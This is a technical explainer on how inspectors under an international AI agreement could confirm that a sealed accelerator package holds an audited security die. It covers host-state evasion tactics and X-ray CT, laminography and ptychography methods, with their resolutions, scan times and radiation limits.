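# How inspectors could confirm that a sealed AI accelerator package contains the audited security die

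## What has to be confirmed after assembly

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic that trains and runs neural networks. Frontier AI developers need large numbers of accelerators and few companies make them, so several proposals for international agreements on AI would check compliance at the accelerator itself. One such proposal would add a small die, a piece of silicon that carries a circuit, next to the compute die, the large and usually proprietary die that runs the AI workload. This security die would measure what the accelerator does, sign a record of it, or block work that an agreement forbids. A factory mounts both dies in a package, the sealed assembly that sits on a circuit board, and neither is visible after that.

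The host owns or makes the accelerators, and the inspector checks them. If they are rival states, the inspector cannot rely on the factory's claims about what went into the package.

### Why an audit stops short of the package

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe a competition in which major states are reluctant to restrain their AI developers without credible assurance that rivals will do the same. A neutral body could inspect everyone and report only who complies. However, Petrie and colleagues think it extremely difficult to find or create a body that all major powers would trust with that authority, so they propose a device instead.

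Such a device is only useful if every party can examine its design, which is the main argument for a separate die. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that a dedicated processor can be smaller and simpler than an accelerator, and that its designers can publish the design without revealing the accelerator maker's trade secrets. A separate die can also save money. Aghanoury, Ghosh and Sehatbakhsh (2025), in *Security Helper Chiplets*, consider ordinary computer security rather than treaties. In their cost model, a chiplet (a die made for packaging with others) is the cheaper way to add security once a company makes more than six variants of a design. The same security chiplet can be packaged with different compute dies, and it can be made with an older manufacturing process (65 nanometres in their model, against 7 for the processors).

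Publishing a chip's design does not show that the factory followed it. Bellemare's *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) lists two separate assumptions behind today's secure chips: that the design is sound and that the manufacturer followed it. These chips lack what Bellemare calls "proof of fabrication", which would let others verify that the physical chip matches its open design. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early proposal for logging AI training on the chips themselves, had the same gap. A state could use a supply-chain attack to disable or fake those logs undetectably, and Shavit left the full solution outside the paper's scope.

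Examining a loose die brings inspectors closer to confirming what is in the sealed package, but the die still has to pass through a packaging plant. *Physical Assurance for Heterogeneous Integration* (Xi, Khan and colleagues, 2022) counts that plant among the possible attackers, since it can embed a malicious component during assembly. Dies can also come from outside the customer's order. The survey of threats to multi-die packages in *ToSHI* (Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues, 2022) includes foundries that make more dies than the customer ordered or copy a competitor's. The most thorough examination destroys a die by removing it layer by layer, so a die examined this way can never go into a product.

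This difficulty arises partly because the security circuit is on a separate die, which is easier to audit but also easier to leave out. If the circuit were part of the compute die, the factory would print both from the same mask, and Petrie and Aarne note that it would then be harder to divert parts before anyone had added the circuit.

### The flexHEG proposal

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is the most detailed proposal of this kind. It combines a guarantee processor, which monitors the accelerator and checks its work against agreed rules, with a secure enclosure that reveals or resists physical tampering. Petrie and Aarne consider making the guarantee processor a standalone chiplet, a block on another die, a plug-in card or a modified network controller. Of these, only the standalone chiplet is a security die.

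They give three options for building trust that nobody has inserted a backdoor. The processor could run its checks on reprogrammable logic, whose regular structure may be easier to inspect. Several manufacturers could each supply a processor, and the device could compare their outputs. Or the designers could publish the design, to be analysed by others and "compared with physical scans of randomly selected chips."

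That phrase is nearly all there is on the subject. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) adds a production regime around it, with manufacturing equipment that will print only the agreed design, testing by someone other than the manufacturer, random allocation of processors to test sites, and observers from each bloc in every facility. After production, about one finished device in a thousand would undergo extensive testing, and inspectors would image the chip in great detail, perhaps for only some of the sampled devices. This short suggestion doesn't specify an instrument, a resolution, a standard for what counts as a match, or a method for a die that is already under a lid.

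Aarne and Petrie judge that an attacker would find it extremely difficult to defeat all of these layers, even for a small number of chips. They may well be right for a factory that admits observers, but most of the layers depend on access to the factory. If the host packages its own accelerators unobserved, or made them before any agreement existed, inspectors can only examine the finished devices, and the methods for doing that are the least developed.

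*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes taking a random sample of chips, removing their layers one by one and scanning each layer with an electron microscope. It lists matching a scanned layout to its design as an open research problem. The method destroys every chip it examines, so confidence in the unopened packages has to come from sampling or from some other kind of measurement.

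### From the lid to the solder balls

The materials in the way determine what those other measurements can detect. The top of a typical accelerator package is a metal lid that passes heat to the cooler, up to 1,200 watts for Nvidia's B200, according to Petrie and Aarne. The dies under the lid usually lie face down, with the bare back of the silicon facing up and the circuits facing the board. The compute dies share the space with high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory dies.

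Microbumps, which are solder joints tens of micrometres across, connect the dies to the interposer. The interposer is a layer of fine wiring that carries data between the dies and supplies them with current. If it is made of silicon, vertical metal connections called through-silicon vias run through it to larger solder joints underneath, called C4 bumps. The C4 bumps rest on the substrate, a small circuit board that spreads the connections out to the solder balls that hold the package to the main board. The interposer has to be large enough to carry every die, and it contains power and ground layers. *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (2026) explains that adding more of these layers reduces electrical noise. For the inspector, they are extra metal between the solder balls and the die.

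*Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs* (2026) compares larger designs with a baseline package. The baseline is a model rather than a measured product, and its dimensions have to be worked back from the enlarged versions. It has eight compute dies, mounted on input/output dies, and eight memory stacks of twelve dies each. These sit on an interposer with 3.2 to 3.5 times the area of the largest field that a lithography machine can expose at once. That field is 33 by 26 millimetres, so the interposer covers roughly 2,700 to 3,000 square millimetres, equivalent to a square a little over five centimetres on a side. A security die of 20 square millimetres would occupy less than 1% of that area, among 96 memory dies and the compute and input/output dies.

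In the same model, about 11 of every 100 baseline packages fail at assembly. An inspector therefore cannot rely on counting security dies into the packaging plant and packages out of it, because the host could attribute a small, steady loss of dies to these failures unless the inspector can also monitor what happens to the failed packages. Aarne and Petrie suggest such a safeguard, in which a trusted facility would destroy failed devices.

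### Presence, conformity, identity and connection

An inspector who wants to rely on the security die in a finished package has to confirm four things separately, because a host can arrange for three of them to hold while the fourth fails.

Presence means that a die with a circuit on it sits at the declared place in the package. The host could leave that place empty, or fill it with blank silicon of the right size, and keep the genuine die on the circuit board or in another machine. The genuine die would still have the audited circuit, be the same die the inspector examined earlier, and answer electrical queries correctly through a relay. The accelerator might even wait for its permission before running. But with the die outside the package, the host could feed it any measurements the host chose. The inspector can only discover that the die is outside by establishing what is under the lid.

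Conformity means that the circuit matches the audited design. Even a small change can be harmful. Xi and colleagues cite a 2008 demonstration in which 1,341 additional logic gates gave an attacker complete high-level access to a processor. If the foundry added such gates before the inspector first recorded the die's electronic identity, every later identity check will succeed because the die is the same one. Some chips derive a secret key from random manufacturing variation, but Bellemare observes that such a key shows that the rest of the chip is as designed only if the key depends on the entire circuit.

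Baker and colleagues divide conformity into two comparisons. The manufactured layout must match the claimed layout, and the claimed layout must correspond to the netlist (the list of logic gates and their connections), with no analogue additions. Auditors can compare the claimed layout with the netlist once for each design. The comparison between silicon and layout applies to each physical die, so it is the one that assembly prevents. Neither comparison would reveal a backdoor that was already in the published design, so the design audit has to look for one.

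Identity means that the die in the package is the individual die that somebody examined before assembly. The main concern is a substitute from an unexamined batch, printed from the same masks and identical in every feature that an image can show. Such a substitute could still do harm, because the layout doesn't determine everything important about a die. For example, the examined die might hold a signing key that it generated while the inspector watched, while the substitute holds one that the host has copied and can use to sign false records. Confirming identity also lets the inspector rely on earlier tests that were only possible while the die was loose, since their results apply only to the die that was tested.

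Connection means that the accelerator depends on the security die. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of a decoy, an open-source security component that is physically present but not functionally part of the chip. The die could be genuine, in its place, and the one the inspector enrolled by recording its fingerprint or public key, while data reaches the compute die over other wires. Petrie and Aarne's interlock design is intended to prevent this by routing all data and instructions into the accelerator through a component that the guarantee processor can read. Whether a given package was built that way depends on its wiring, most of which lies outside the security die. A cautious inspector would also have to consider that an accelerator might depend on the die during an inspection and switch to another path afterwards.

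### What the inspector compares with

The inspector can confirm something from an image or electrical measurement only by comparing it with a reference that shows the expected result. There are three kinds of reference.

A factory makes a chip's masks from a layout file. The layout of an open security die is public, and inspectors don't have to rely on the manufacturer's honesty for it. This is a considerable advantage over ordinary chip inspection. Vashistha and colleagues expect that a company assembling chiplets from several suppliers will not get their layouts, because the suppliers treat them as confidential. The compute die's layout is usually proprietary and the interposer's may be too, so inspectors are least likely to have a drawing of the connections between the dies.

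A trusted sample, often called a golden sample, is a die or package known to be good. Xi and colleagues say that one is often difficult or impossible to obtain, and that even with one, it can be hard to tell whether a difference in the packaging material comes from tampering, noise or a change in magnification. In a treaty setting, the host would normally supply the sample, which is circular because the host is also the party being inspected. An inspector can avoid this by measuring some packages intact and then opening them to check the silicon. If the silicon is correct, the earlier measurements can serve as a reference for packages that stay closed, provided that normal variation between packages is small enough for a substitution to stand out.

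Comparing a unit with an earlier measurement of itself avoids the variation between units. This comparison is suited to checking that the unit is the same one, and it can show that somebody has changed the package since the last visit. But it can't reveal a fault that was already present at enrolment, such as extra gates in the die, because the earlier measurement would include that fault too.

### What the host can do

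The host controls assembly, so it chooses what goes under the lid, what the interposer connects, and which materials lie above and below the security die. It may also control much more than assembly. Baker and colleagues consider cases in which a government has hardware designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users all colluding against the inspector. In those cases, the inspector cannot follow the usual practice in hardware security of trusting at least one of them.

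The host also knows the inspection methods. Aarne and Petrie would rather publish them and gain outside scrutiny. They argue that secrecy would achieve little because the likely attackers are the participating states, which will know how the oversight works. A host can therefore buy the same X-ray machine as the inspector and test substitutes until one passes.

A state under verification can also prepare years in advance. Petrie and Aarne note that it may help design and manufacture the devices that will monitor it, possibly with hundreds of specialists, and could introduce weaknesses that only it knows how to exploit. As an industry precedent, they cite Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped modify cars to pass emissions tests they should have failed.

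The need to avoid detection constrains the host. Petrie and Aarne treat a state under verification as a covert adversary, one that cheats only if it expects to get away with it, since a state willing to break the agreement openly would have no need to deceive an inspector. According to Aarne and Petrie, the host would need a large number of compromised devices to get around limits on AI development, but may need only one to extract a powerful model from the monitored hardware.

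## X-ray images and CT scans of the whole package

An X-ray scan shows the inside of a package without opening it. Chip companies already use such scans to find cracked joints and misplaced dies, so an inspector could buy the equipment today. However, how much a scan reveals depends on the package, which the host chooses.

### From the X-ray tube to a three-dimensional image

In an X-ray tube, a beam of electrons hits a metal target, and X-rays spread out in a cone from the spot where the beam lands. Some pass through the package to a flat detector on the other side. Copper and solder absorb more X-rays than silicon or plastic, so metal parts cast darker shadows. Because the rays diverge, the shadows are larger than the parts. The magnification is the distance from source to detector divided by the distance from source to package.

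The width of the X-ray source's spot limits the sharpness of the image, since each point of the spot casts a slightly displaced shadow. At the package, the blur is the spot's width multiplied by (1 − 1/M), where M is the magnification. *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology* (Yahyaei, Khan and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated production-line scan with a spot 10 micrometres wide, the package 15 cm from the source and the detector 35 cm beyond the package. M is then about 3.3 and the blur 7 micrometres, which matches the resolution the paper reports. A smaller spot gives a sharper image, but the scan takes longer because the electron beam must be weaker to avoid melting the target, and so produces fewer X-rays.

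In a single X-ray image, the lid, dies, interposer and solder balls overlap. To separate them, a computed tomography (CT) scanner turns the package and records hundreds or thousands of images from different angles. A program then divides the volume into small cubes, called voxels, and calculates how strongly each one must absorb X-rays to account for all the images.

Finally, the inspector lines up the result with a reference, such as the security die's public layout, which shows the position of every solder joint.

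### Getting through the lid

Each successive layer of a material absorbs the same fraction of the X-rays that reach it. For a thickness x, the intensity that gets through is therefore

I = I₀ exp(−μx)

where I₀ is the intensity that arrives and μ is the attenuation coefficient, which depends on the material and on the energy of the X-rays. NIST, the US standards institute, publishes μ divided by density. For copper the value is 2.613 square centimetres per gram at 50 kiloelectronvolts (keV, a measure of the energy of each X-ray photon) and 0.4584 at 100 keV. The Particle Data Group's *Atomic and nuclear properties of copper (Cu)* gives a density of 8.96 grams per cubic centimetre, so μ is 23.4 per centimetre at 50 keV and 4.11 at 100 keV. For a copper lid 2 mm thick, μx comes to 4.68 and 0.82. The lid lets through about 0.9% of the 50 keV photons and 44% of the 100 keV photons.

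Turning the package over doesn't help, because the rays cross the lid either on the way in or on the way out. To get through a thick lid, the inspector has to use higher energies, at which fine wiring also absorbs less and so stands out less. A copper wire one micrometre thick removes 0.23% of a 50 keV beam but only 0.04% of a 100 keV beam. Photons arrive at random, so a count of N photons fluctuates by about √N, and a dip of 0.04% only equals that fluctuation once a detector pixel has counted about six million photons. At 50 keV, about 180,000 would be enough, but the lid stops so many of the photons that the source would have to send about 20 million towards each pixel, compared with 13 million at 100 keV. These figures are for one wire in one image with nothing else in the way, and a scan combines many images.

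A real tube also emits a range of energies. Dense parts absorb the lower-energy X-rays first, so the remaining beam penetrates more easily than a calculation with a single μ would predict. This effect, called beam hardening, leaves false streaks and shading in the reconstructed image. Yahyaei and colleagues note that it usually appears around C4 bumps, which are large and dense. The bumps lie directly under the interposer, so the false shading appears close to the wiring an inspector would most like to trace.

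### Why flat packages suit a tilted scan

In ordinary CT, the package turns about an axis at right angles to the beam. A flat package standing upright is edge-on to the source a quarter turn after facing it, and the rays then have to cross the full width of the copper lid. If the lid is 60 mm wide, about two photons in 100 billion would get through at 100 keV. The source also has to stay at least 30 mm from the axis so that the edge of the package can clear it. Even small packages have to move away from the source for CT, which reduces magnification and detail (SMT007 Magazine, 2025).

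Laminography avoids both problems by tilting the axis. The package turns like a record on a turntable while the beam passes through it at a slant. At 45 degrees, each ray's path through a 2 mm lid is 2.8 mm long throughout the rotation, and 31% of the 100 keV photons get through. The source can be within millimetres of the surface. The method doesn't always need a special machine. *Laminography as a tool for imaging large-size samples with high resolution* (2024) cites a group that used it on a conventional industrial CT scanner.

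However, a tilted scan never captures the edge-on views that best separate one thin horizontal layer from the next. *Advanced Brain Tissue Imaging with Data-Consistent Diffusion Priors in Laminographic X-Ray Nanoimaging* (2026) describes this gap as a cone of missing spatial frequencies. As a result, objects in the reconstruction stretch along the rotation axis and neighbouring layers mix.

Vendors' accounts of how much this matters in practice depend partly on which scanner they sell. ZEISS's *XRM vs 2.5D Laminography Techniques* compares the two methods on an interposer package 50 mm square. Full-rotation CT showed the metal layers, the C4 bumps and the cracks and voids in them. In the laminography image, the solder looked elongated, the voids were distorted and one metal layer was missing. ZEISS makes the full-rotation instrument, which magnifies the image at the detector so that the package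 need not be close to the source. Nikon's *Tilted CT* promotes a tilted scanner and reports a test in which the tilted scanner took less than an hour and an X-ray microscope took more than seven.

Both companies could be right, since one is comparing image quality and the other speed. A factory checking solder joints may be able to tolerate a scan that misses a metal layer, but an inspector looking for an undeclared connection can't. The interposer is a stack of thin metal layers, so a bypass wire could blend into the power layer above it. Laminography is therefore better suited to finding dies and joints, and any region where the wiring matters also needs a full-rotation scan.

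### Scans of the Nvidia P100

The best published evidence on an actual AI accelerator comes from Nvidia's Tesla P100, a 2016 product with its compute die and memory stacks on a silicon interposer. Yahyaei and colleagues show the same kind of cross-section, through the C4 bumps and the substrate, at resolutions of 1.28 and 0.7 micrometres, and report that the finer scan is significantly more detailed. If the voxels shrink in proportion, the finer scan needs about six times as many to cover the same volume.

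The die, interposer, substrate, microbumps and through-silicon vias are distinguishable in the 0.7-micrometre scan. But even at this scale, Yahyaei and colleagues could not adequately resolve the redistribution layers, the fine wiring inside the interposer directly beneath the microbumps. They call this region the most challenging in the package.

The image fails at the fine wiring, which inspectors need to see because it determines whether the accelerator's data passes through the security die. The P100 is also a decade old, and newer packages have finer wiring.

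### Predicting what a scan will show

*Assessing Compatibility of Advanced IC Packages to X-ray Based Physical Inspection* (Khan, Xi and colleagues, 2024), from the group behind the P100 scans, tries to predict such failures from a package's dimensions. It proposes a score for how well a design suits X-ray inspection, calculated as a weighted average of scores for six dimensions, such as the pitch of the bumps (the distance between the centres of neighbouring bumps). Each dimension has a threshold, set as a multiple of the scanner's resolution. A dimension equal to its threshold scores zero. Larger values approach 1 and smaller ones approach −1, along an inverse-tangent curve.

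Khan and colleagues tested the score on an area of the P100 near the edges of its dies:

| Dimension | Threshold (µm) | P100 value (µm) | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bump pitch | 500 | 870 | 0.742 | 0.25 |
| Bump to fine wiring | 375 | 470 | 0.157 | 0.20 |
| Spacing between redistribution layers | 250 | 170 | −0.502 | 0.10 |
| Pitch of fine wiring | 125 | under 50 | −0.689 | 0.10 |
| Fine wiring to through-silicon via | 50 | 50 | 0.000 | 0.10 |
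| Pitch of through-silicon vias | 125 | 1,400 | 0.981 | 0.25 |

The scans matched the individual scores, clearly showing the bumps and through-silicon vias but not the fine wiring under the dies. The overall score was still positive, at 0.343, because bumps and vias carry half of the weight. That average may suit a manufacturer concerned mainly with faulty joints, but an inspector should use the lowest score, because a host could exploit any one kind of wiring that the scan can't resolve.

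A test on one product is weak evidence, and the article's numbers are not entirely consistent. The article gives the resolution as 0.5 micrometres, but the thresholds and scores in the table correspond to 5 micrometres. At 0.5 micrometres, the 170-micrometre spacing would easily pass the threshold, yet the wiring was unclear. The bump pitch of 870 micrometres is also much larger than the roughly 300 micrometres that the article gives as typical for C4 bumps.

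Yahyaei and colleagues later published different example thresholds. They recommend that a feature be two to three times as large as the resolution, and that fine wiring have a pitch of at least three times the resolution. This simpler rule fits the P100 quite well. At a resolution of 0.7 micrometres, it requires a pitch of 2.1 micrometres, and Khan and colleagues list about 2 micrometres as typical for redistribution layers. By the same rule, a scanner with a resolution of 0.5 micrometres should just be able to separate such wires, if noise and beam hardening permit.

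In about 40 simulations, Yahyaei and colleagues varied four dimensions and materials to see what made defective microbumps easier to distinguish from sound ones. Microbump size mattered most, followed by interposer thickness. Design rules based on such results could be more useful to a treaty than to a factory, because the parties could write them into the design. An agreement could require large microbumps, a thin interposer and widely spaced wires around the security die. But wider spacing leaves room for fewer wires, and the interlock that Petrie and Aarne propose would have to carry all of the accelerator's data.

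### Scan time and data

Laboratory scanners have become fast. *AI-Driven Non-Destructive Characterization for Advanced Packaging* (Craig and Asadi) describes the University of Florida's scanner, a Sigray Apex, which produces a three-dimensional image at a resolution of 0.5 micrometres in under 15 minutes. It accepts samples up to 300 mm across and can do both CT and laminography. *Advancing Semiconductor Packaging with Micro- and Nano-Scale 3D X-Ray* (Gelb, Gul and colleagues, 2026) reports a resolution of about 0.35 micrometres for a machine that zooms in on part of a sample. Finer scans are much slower. Slides from IEEE (2024), an engineering society, give 12 hours for a scan at 0.25 micrometres.

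The 15-minute figure can't apply to an entire accelerator. A 60 × 60 × 2 mm package contains about 7 trillion one-micrometre voxels (60,000 × 60,000 × 2,000), which take up 14 terabytes at 16 bits each. Halving the voxel width multiplies this by eight, to about 115 terabytes.

Scanning the whole package at a resolution of 0.5 micrometres would take about 46 days, while scanning only a security die of 20 square millimetres would take a little over six hours. These estimates assume 15 minutes per scan and a detector 3,000 pixels across. The IEEE slides give a voxel size of just under 0.3 micrometres at that resolution, so each scan would cover a field about 0.9 mm wide. The whole package would need roughly 4,400 such fields, and the die about 25.

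Inspectors would therefore have to work in stages, first scanning the whole package coarsely and then scanning selected regions more finely, much as Gelb and colleagues describe for finding defects. With 10-micrometre voxels, a scan of the whole package takes up only 14 gigabytes, and a die 4.5 mm wide is still 450 voxels across. A host that knows the procedure would put anything it wants to hide in a region that only gets the coarse scan. Inspectors could counter this by choosing some of the regions for fine scanning at random after the host has handed over the package.

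Machine learning can also shorten the scans. *AI-Powered Super-Resolution for Scalable and Efficient 3D X-Ray Inspection of 3D-Stacked HBMs* reports up to 80% less scanning time for stacks of high-bandwidth memory, using a neural network that sharpens images made from fewer views. Such a network fills in detail that its training images make likely. That is reasonable for a factory looking for familiar defects, but an inspector looking for an undeclared wire needs detail that the detector actually recorded.

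### What an inspector could conclude from a scan

A whole-package scan is most useful for checking that a die is present. It can show whether silicon of the right size sits at the declared place and whether solder joints attach it to the interposer. Khan and colleagues give a typical density of about 400 microbumps per square millimetre, so a 20-square-millimetre security die would have about 8,000 joints to compare with the public layout. An empty site or filler silicon without bumps would fail this check.

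Instead of plain filler, a careful host could use a blank piece of silicon and add bumps in the right pattern with ordinary packaging equipment. The outline and joints would then be correct, so the inspector would need another method to establish that the silicon contains a working circuit.

The scan can also reveal undeclared dies, their joints and the coarser wiring of the substrate. This makes it harder to hide a second controller that takes over when the inspector leaves. But the host could instead build the extra circuit into the interposer. Yahyaei and colleagues describe a shift from passive interposers, which contain only wiring, to active ones, which also contain transistors. A bypass built into an active interposer would add no die outline or unexpected bumps.

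Scans of the whole package fall far short of confirming that the security die matches its audited design. If the die uses a 65-nanometre process, its finest wires are around 0.1 micrometres wide, but a scanner with a resolution of 0.5 micrometres can clearly show only features of at least 1 to 1.5 micrometres. The transistors are even harder to see because they are mostly silicon with traces of other elements, and absorb X-rays almost exactly as the surrounding silicon does.

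A scan of the whole package would miss the 1,341 malicious gates in the demonstration that Xi and colleagues cite. At about 1.5 square micrometres per gate, they would fit in a square 45 micrometres on a side, about the size of one microbump. That square would be many voxels wide, but the scan would blur the wires that distinguish one circuit from another, so the added gates would look like any other logic. X-ray methods with nanometre resolution can separate those wires, but only over much smaller regions.

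Flaws in the solder may give some evidence of a package's identity. Some twenty years ago, the European synchrotron ESRF used laminography with voxels of 1.4 micrometres to scan a chip with solder bumps, and found many small voids in the joints. If the pattern of voids differs from package to package, an inspector could record it at the first visit and look for it at the next. The pattern would have to survive use, though, and the package that ZEISS scanned after repeated heating and cooling had cracks as well as voids. The pattern would also identify the assembled package rather than the die, so it could not link the die to any test made before assembly.

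### Memory stacks, finer joints and added metal

High-bandwidth memory degrades the X-ray image of everything near it. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *X-ray Inspection Becoming Essential In Advanced Packaging*, the many layers in each stack produce significant scatter and noise. Operators compensate by adjusting the energy, power and exposure time for the layer they want to see. In a tilted scan, stacks beside the security die also interfere, because a ray that crosses the die at 45 degrees may also pass through anything within a millimetre or two of it. An agreement could reduce the problem by requiring some clear space around the die.

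Inspectors will find it harder to check every connection against the layout if the manufacturer uses hybrid bonding, which joins copper pads on two pieces of silicon directly, without solder. Khan and colleagues give a density of more than 10,000 connections per square millimetre, which means a pitch below 10 micrometres. Yahyaei and colleagues' example threshold for bumps is 50 times the resolution, or 17.5 micrometres for the 0.35-micrometre scanner. Gelb and colleagues still present hybrid bonding as a target for that scanner, mainly for finding voids and misaligned pads, so an inspector may be able to see that two dies are bonded.

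A host could also add metal to obstruct the X-rays. A copper lid 4 mm thick instead of 2 mm still passes 19% of photons at 100 keV, so a thicker lid would mostly make the scan take longer. A block of denser metal over the security die could spoil the image completely, but inspectors would easily see the block. Their best response is probably to have a rule, agreed in advance, that any package they can't scan properly either fails the inspection or is opened. Without that rule, the host could defend the metal as part of the cooling system.

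### Radiation damage to memory

X-rays can trap electric charge in a chip's insulating layers, which can change how its transistors behave. NXP's *Process for X-ray Inspection of Packaged Semiconductor Parts* (2021) calls X-ray inspection invasive for this reason and advises users to control the dose. The host could reasonably object if scanning shortened the life of expensive accelerators.

The published thresholds for radiation damage are rough. *Minimising radiation doses*, an older guide, puts them at 5,000 to 15,000 rads for flash memory (a rad is a hundredth of a joule absorbed per kilogram), 15,000 to 50,000 for DRAM (the type of memory in high-bandwidth stacks) and 15,000 to 70,000 for microprocessors. Flash is the most sensitive, which matters if the security die keeps its program or its signing key in flash. The guide's method for staying below the limits is to measure the dose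 rate at each stage of the inspection, multiply it by the time spent there and add up the results.

Low-energy X-rays cause much of the damage to flash memory. In *Effects of X-ray Exposure on NOR and NAND Flash Memories*, 12 keV photons caused the highest error rate of the energies tested, and thin copper or aluminium filters prevented data corruption even in long exposures. An accelerator's lid is already a thick filter. By NIST's figures, 2 mm of copper stops practically every photon at 15 keV or below. An inspector could therefore reduce the dose to the memory by placing the source on the lid side, although higher-energy photons would still reach it.

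It is less clear how well high-bandwidth memory tolerates hours of fine scanning. Semiconductor Engineering calls overexposure a significant concern for it but gives no threshold. SMT007 Magazine reports that inspection doses typically cause no immediate failures and that hidden damage probably affects only a small percentage of parts. The same article calls for ageing studies of DRAM after exposure. A small percentage could still be serious for a host with a hundred thousand accelerators, and repeated visits would add to the dose. Inspectors could limit the problem by recording the dose each unit receives and testing its memory before and after scanning. The tests would also make it harder for a host to blame the scan for a fault that was already there.

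## X-ray imaging fine enough to show circuits

A scan of the whole package blurs the wires inside the security die, so inspectors can't use it to compare the circuit with the audited design. X-rays have a wavelength of a fraction of a nanometre, far smaller than any wire on a chip, but no existing lens focuses them finely enough to take advantage of this. Ptychography computes the image instead of forming it with a lens. Physicists have used it to image individual transistors in a modern chip, but only in a tiny piece that they had cut out first.

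### How ptychography works

The method needs a coherent beam, one whose waves stay in step across its width. When the beam passes through a chip, the wires scatter it, and the scattered waves reinforce each other in some directions and cancel in others. A detector behind the chip records the resulting bright and dark fringes, called a diffraction pattern. *The Naked Chip* (Levi and Aeppli, 2022) describes an early experiment in which the detector stood about 7 metres from the sample.

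Many different structures could produce the same pattern, because the detector records how strong the waves are but not their phase (how far each wave is through its cycle). The microscope therefore moves the chip in steps smaller than the width of the beam and records a pattern at each step. Because neighbouring spots overlap, each part of the chip contributes to several patterns, and a wrong structure is unlikely to fit them all.

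For a beam centred at position r_j, the recorded pattern is

I_j = |F[P(r − r_j) O(r)]|²

where P describes the beam, O describes how the chip changes the wave at each point, and F is the Fourier transform, which converts the wave leaving the chip into the wave reaching a distant detector. A typical algorithm starts with a guess at P and O and calculates the pattern for one spot. It keeps the calculated phases, replaces the calculated intensities with the measured ones, and works backwards to a better guess. It then moves to the next spot, and goes round all of them many times until the guess fits the data.

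This produces a flat map of how much the chip absorbs and delays the X-rays. The microscope repeats this with the chip turned to hundreds of angles, and software combines the maps into a three-dimensional image, as in ordinary CT.

### Why it needs a synchrotron

A beam is coherent over a width of roughly λd/s, where λ is the wavelength, d the distance from the source and s the source's width. An inspector could make the beam from an X-ray tube coherent by placing the chip far from the tube or using a narrow pinhole, but would lose almost all the photons. A synchrotron is a large ring-shaped accelerator in which magnets bend the path of very fast electrons, making them emit intense, narrow beams of X-rays. *Three-Dimensional Chip Imaging* (Woo, 2020) counts more than a dozen suitable synchrotrons worldwide.

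In *Quantitative phase nano-imaging with a laboratory source*, Fardin, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) tried ptychography with a bright laboratory X-ray source that fires electrons at a jet of liquid metal. Only about five photons a second reached the detector, so each diffraction pattern took eight minutes to record. A flat image 20 micrometres square, with a resolution of 300 nanometres, took 48 hours. At that speed, one flat image of a square millimetre would take almost 14 years.

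Another laboratory method comes closer without using ptychography. In *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026) coated the back of a chip with platinum and aimed an electron microscope's beam at the platinum. This produced X-rays from a spot less than 100 nanometres wide and 10 micrometres from the circuit, which cast shadows on the detector about 25,000 times larger than the wires. The chip was made with a 130-nanometre process (the name does not give the width of every wire). The images showed its 160-nanometre wires clearly, with a resolution of 75 to 80 nanometres.

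A security die made with a 65-nanometre process would be a borderline case for this instrument, since its finest wires are about 100 nanometres wide. Fonseca and colleagues expect to double the resolution in their next experiment. Speed is a bigger problem. They scanned about 1,200 cubic micrometres in just over ten hours and found that two hours of data would have been enough. Even at that rate, scanning a square millimetre of circuitry 5 micrometres deep would take nearly a year. They also had to thin the chip on both sides, leaving six layers of circuitry and 8.6 micrometres of silicon.

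### From 14.6 to 4 nanometres

The first ptychographic images of a commercial processor appeared in 2017. Levi, Aeppli and their collaborators removed the packaging from a 22-nanometre-generation Intel Pentium and cut out a cylinder 10 micrometres wide. *High-resolution non-destructive three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits* reports a resolution of 14.6 nanometres and covers chips of both known and unknown design.

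The group cut out a cylinder because its X-rays penetrated only about 30 micrometres, so a whole chip turned edge-on would have blocked them. In 2019 the group avoided cutting by tilting the rotation axis, as in laminography of whole packages. This method, ptychographic laminography, reached a resolution of 18.9 nanometres on a chip from the 16-nanometre generation, but the group still had to polish the silicon down to a thickness of 20 micrometres.

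The 2019 experiment is especially relevant to an inspector because it compared the chip with its layout. Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues (2020), in *Chip Scan*, confirmed that the connections in part of the metal layer nearest the transistors matched the design file. When they replaced a small part of that layer in the file with a false pattern, a program found the mismatch automatically.

This was a fairly easy test, since a block of false wiring differs from the real circuit in many places. A host would make the smallest change that served its purpose, perhaps moving a few connections. It might instead leave the metal unchanged and alter the trace elements that determine how a transistor behaves. Holler and colleagues think the same microscope could detect those elements from the X-rays they emit, but they compared only the metal.

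Progress then stalled until the group discovered that its beam was wobbling, which blurred the diffraction pattern in long exposures. In *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography*, Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues solved this by taking many exposures of a few milliseconds at each spot. Each exposure was too faint to use alone, so an algorithm worked out where the beam was in each one and added together those with the beam in the same place. It corrected movements of about 20 nanometres.

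In 2024 the group used burst ptychography to image part of a commercial chip from the 7-nanometre generation at a resolution of 4 nanometres, fine enough to show individual transistors. According to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*, the sample was less than 5 micrometres across, and the researchers had cut it out with a focused ion beam.

Thicker samples are harder to image because the depth over which the image stays sharp shrinks with the square of the resolution, falling to a quarter when the resolution is twice as fine. A second algorithm extended the depth at least tenfold, which helped with a sample a few micrometres thick but would fall far short for a package several millimetres thick. Holler (2026), in *Instrumentation for high-resolution 3D imaging via X-ray ptychography at the SLS*, still cites the 4-nanometre image as the group's best result.

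### How long a square millimetre would take

The group reported a speed of 14,000 resolution elements per second. This appears to count three-dimensional elements of the finished image, not detector readings, which are far more numerous. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) gives 40 hours for the data collection, enough for about 2 billion elements at that speed. If each is a cube 4 nanometres wide, together they fill about 130 cubic micrometres, the volume of a cylinder 5 micrometres wide and 6.6 micrometres tall, which is consistent with the size of the sample.

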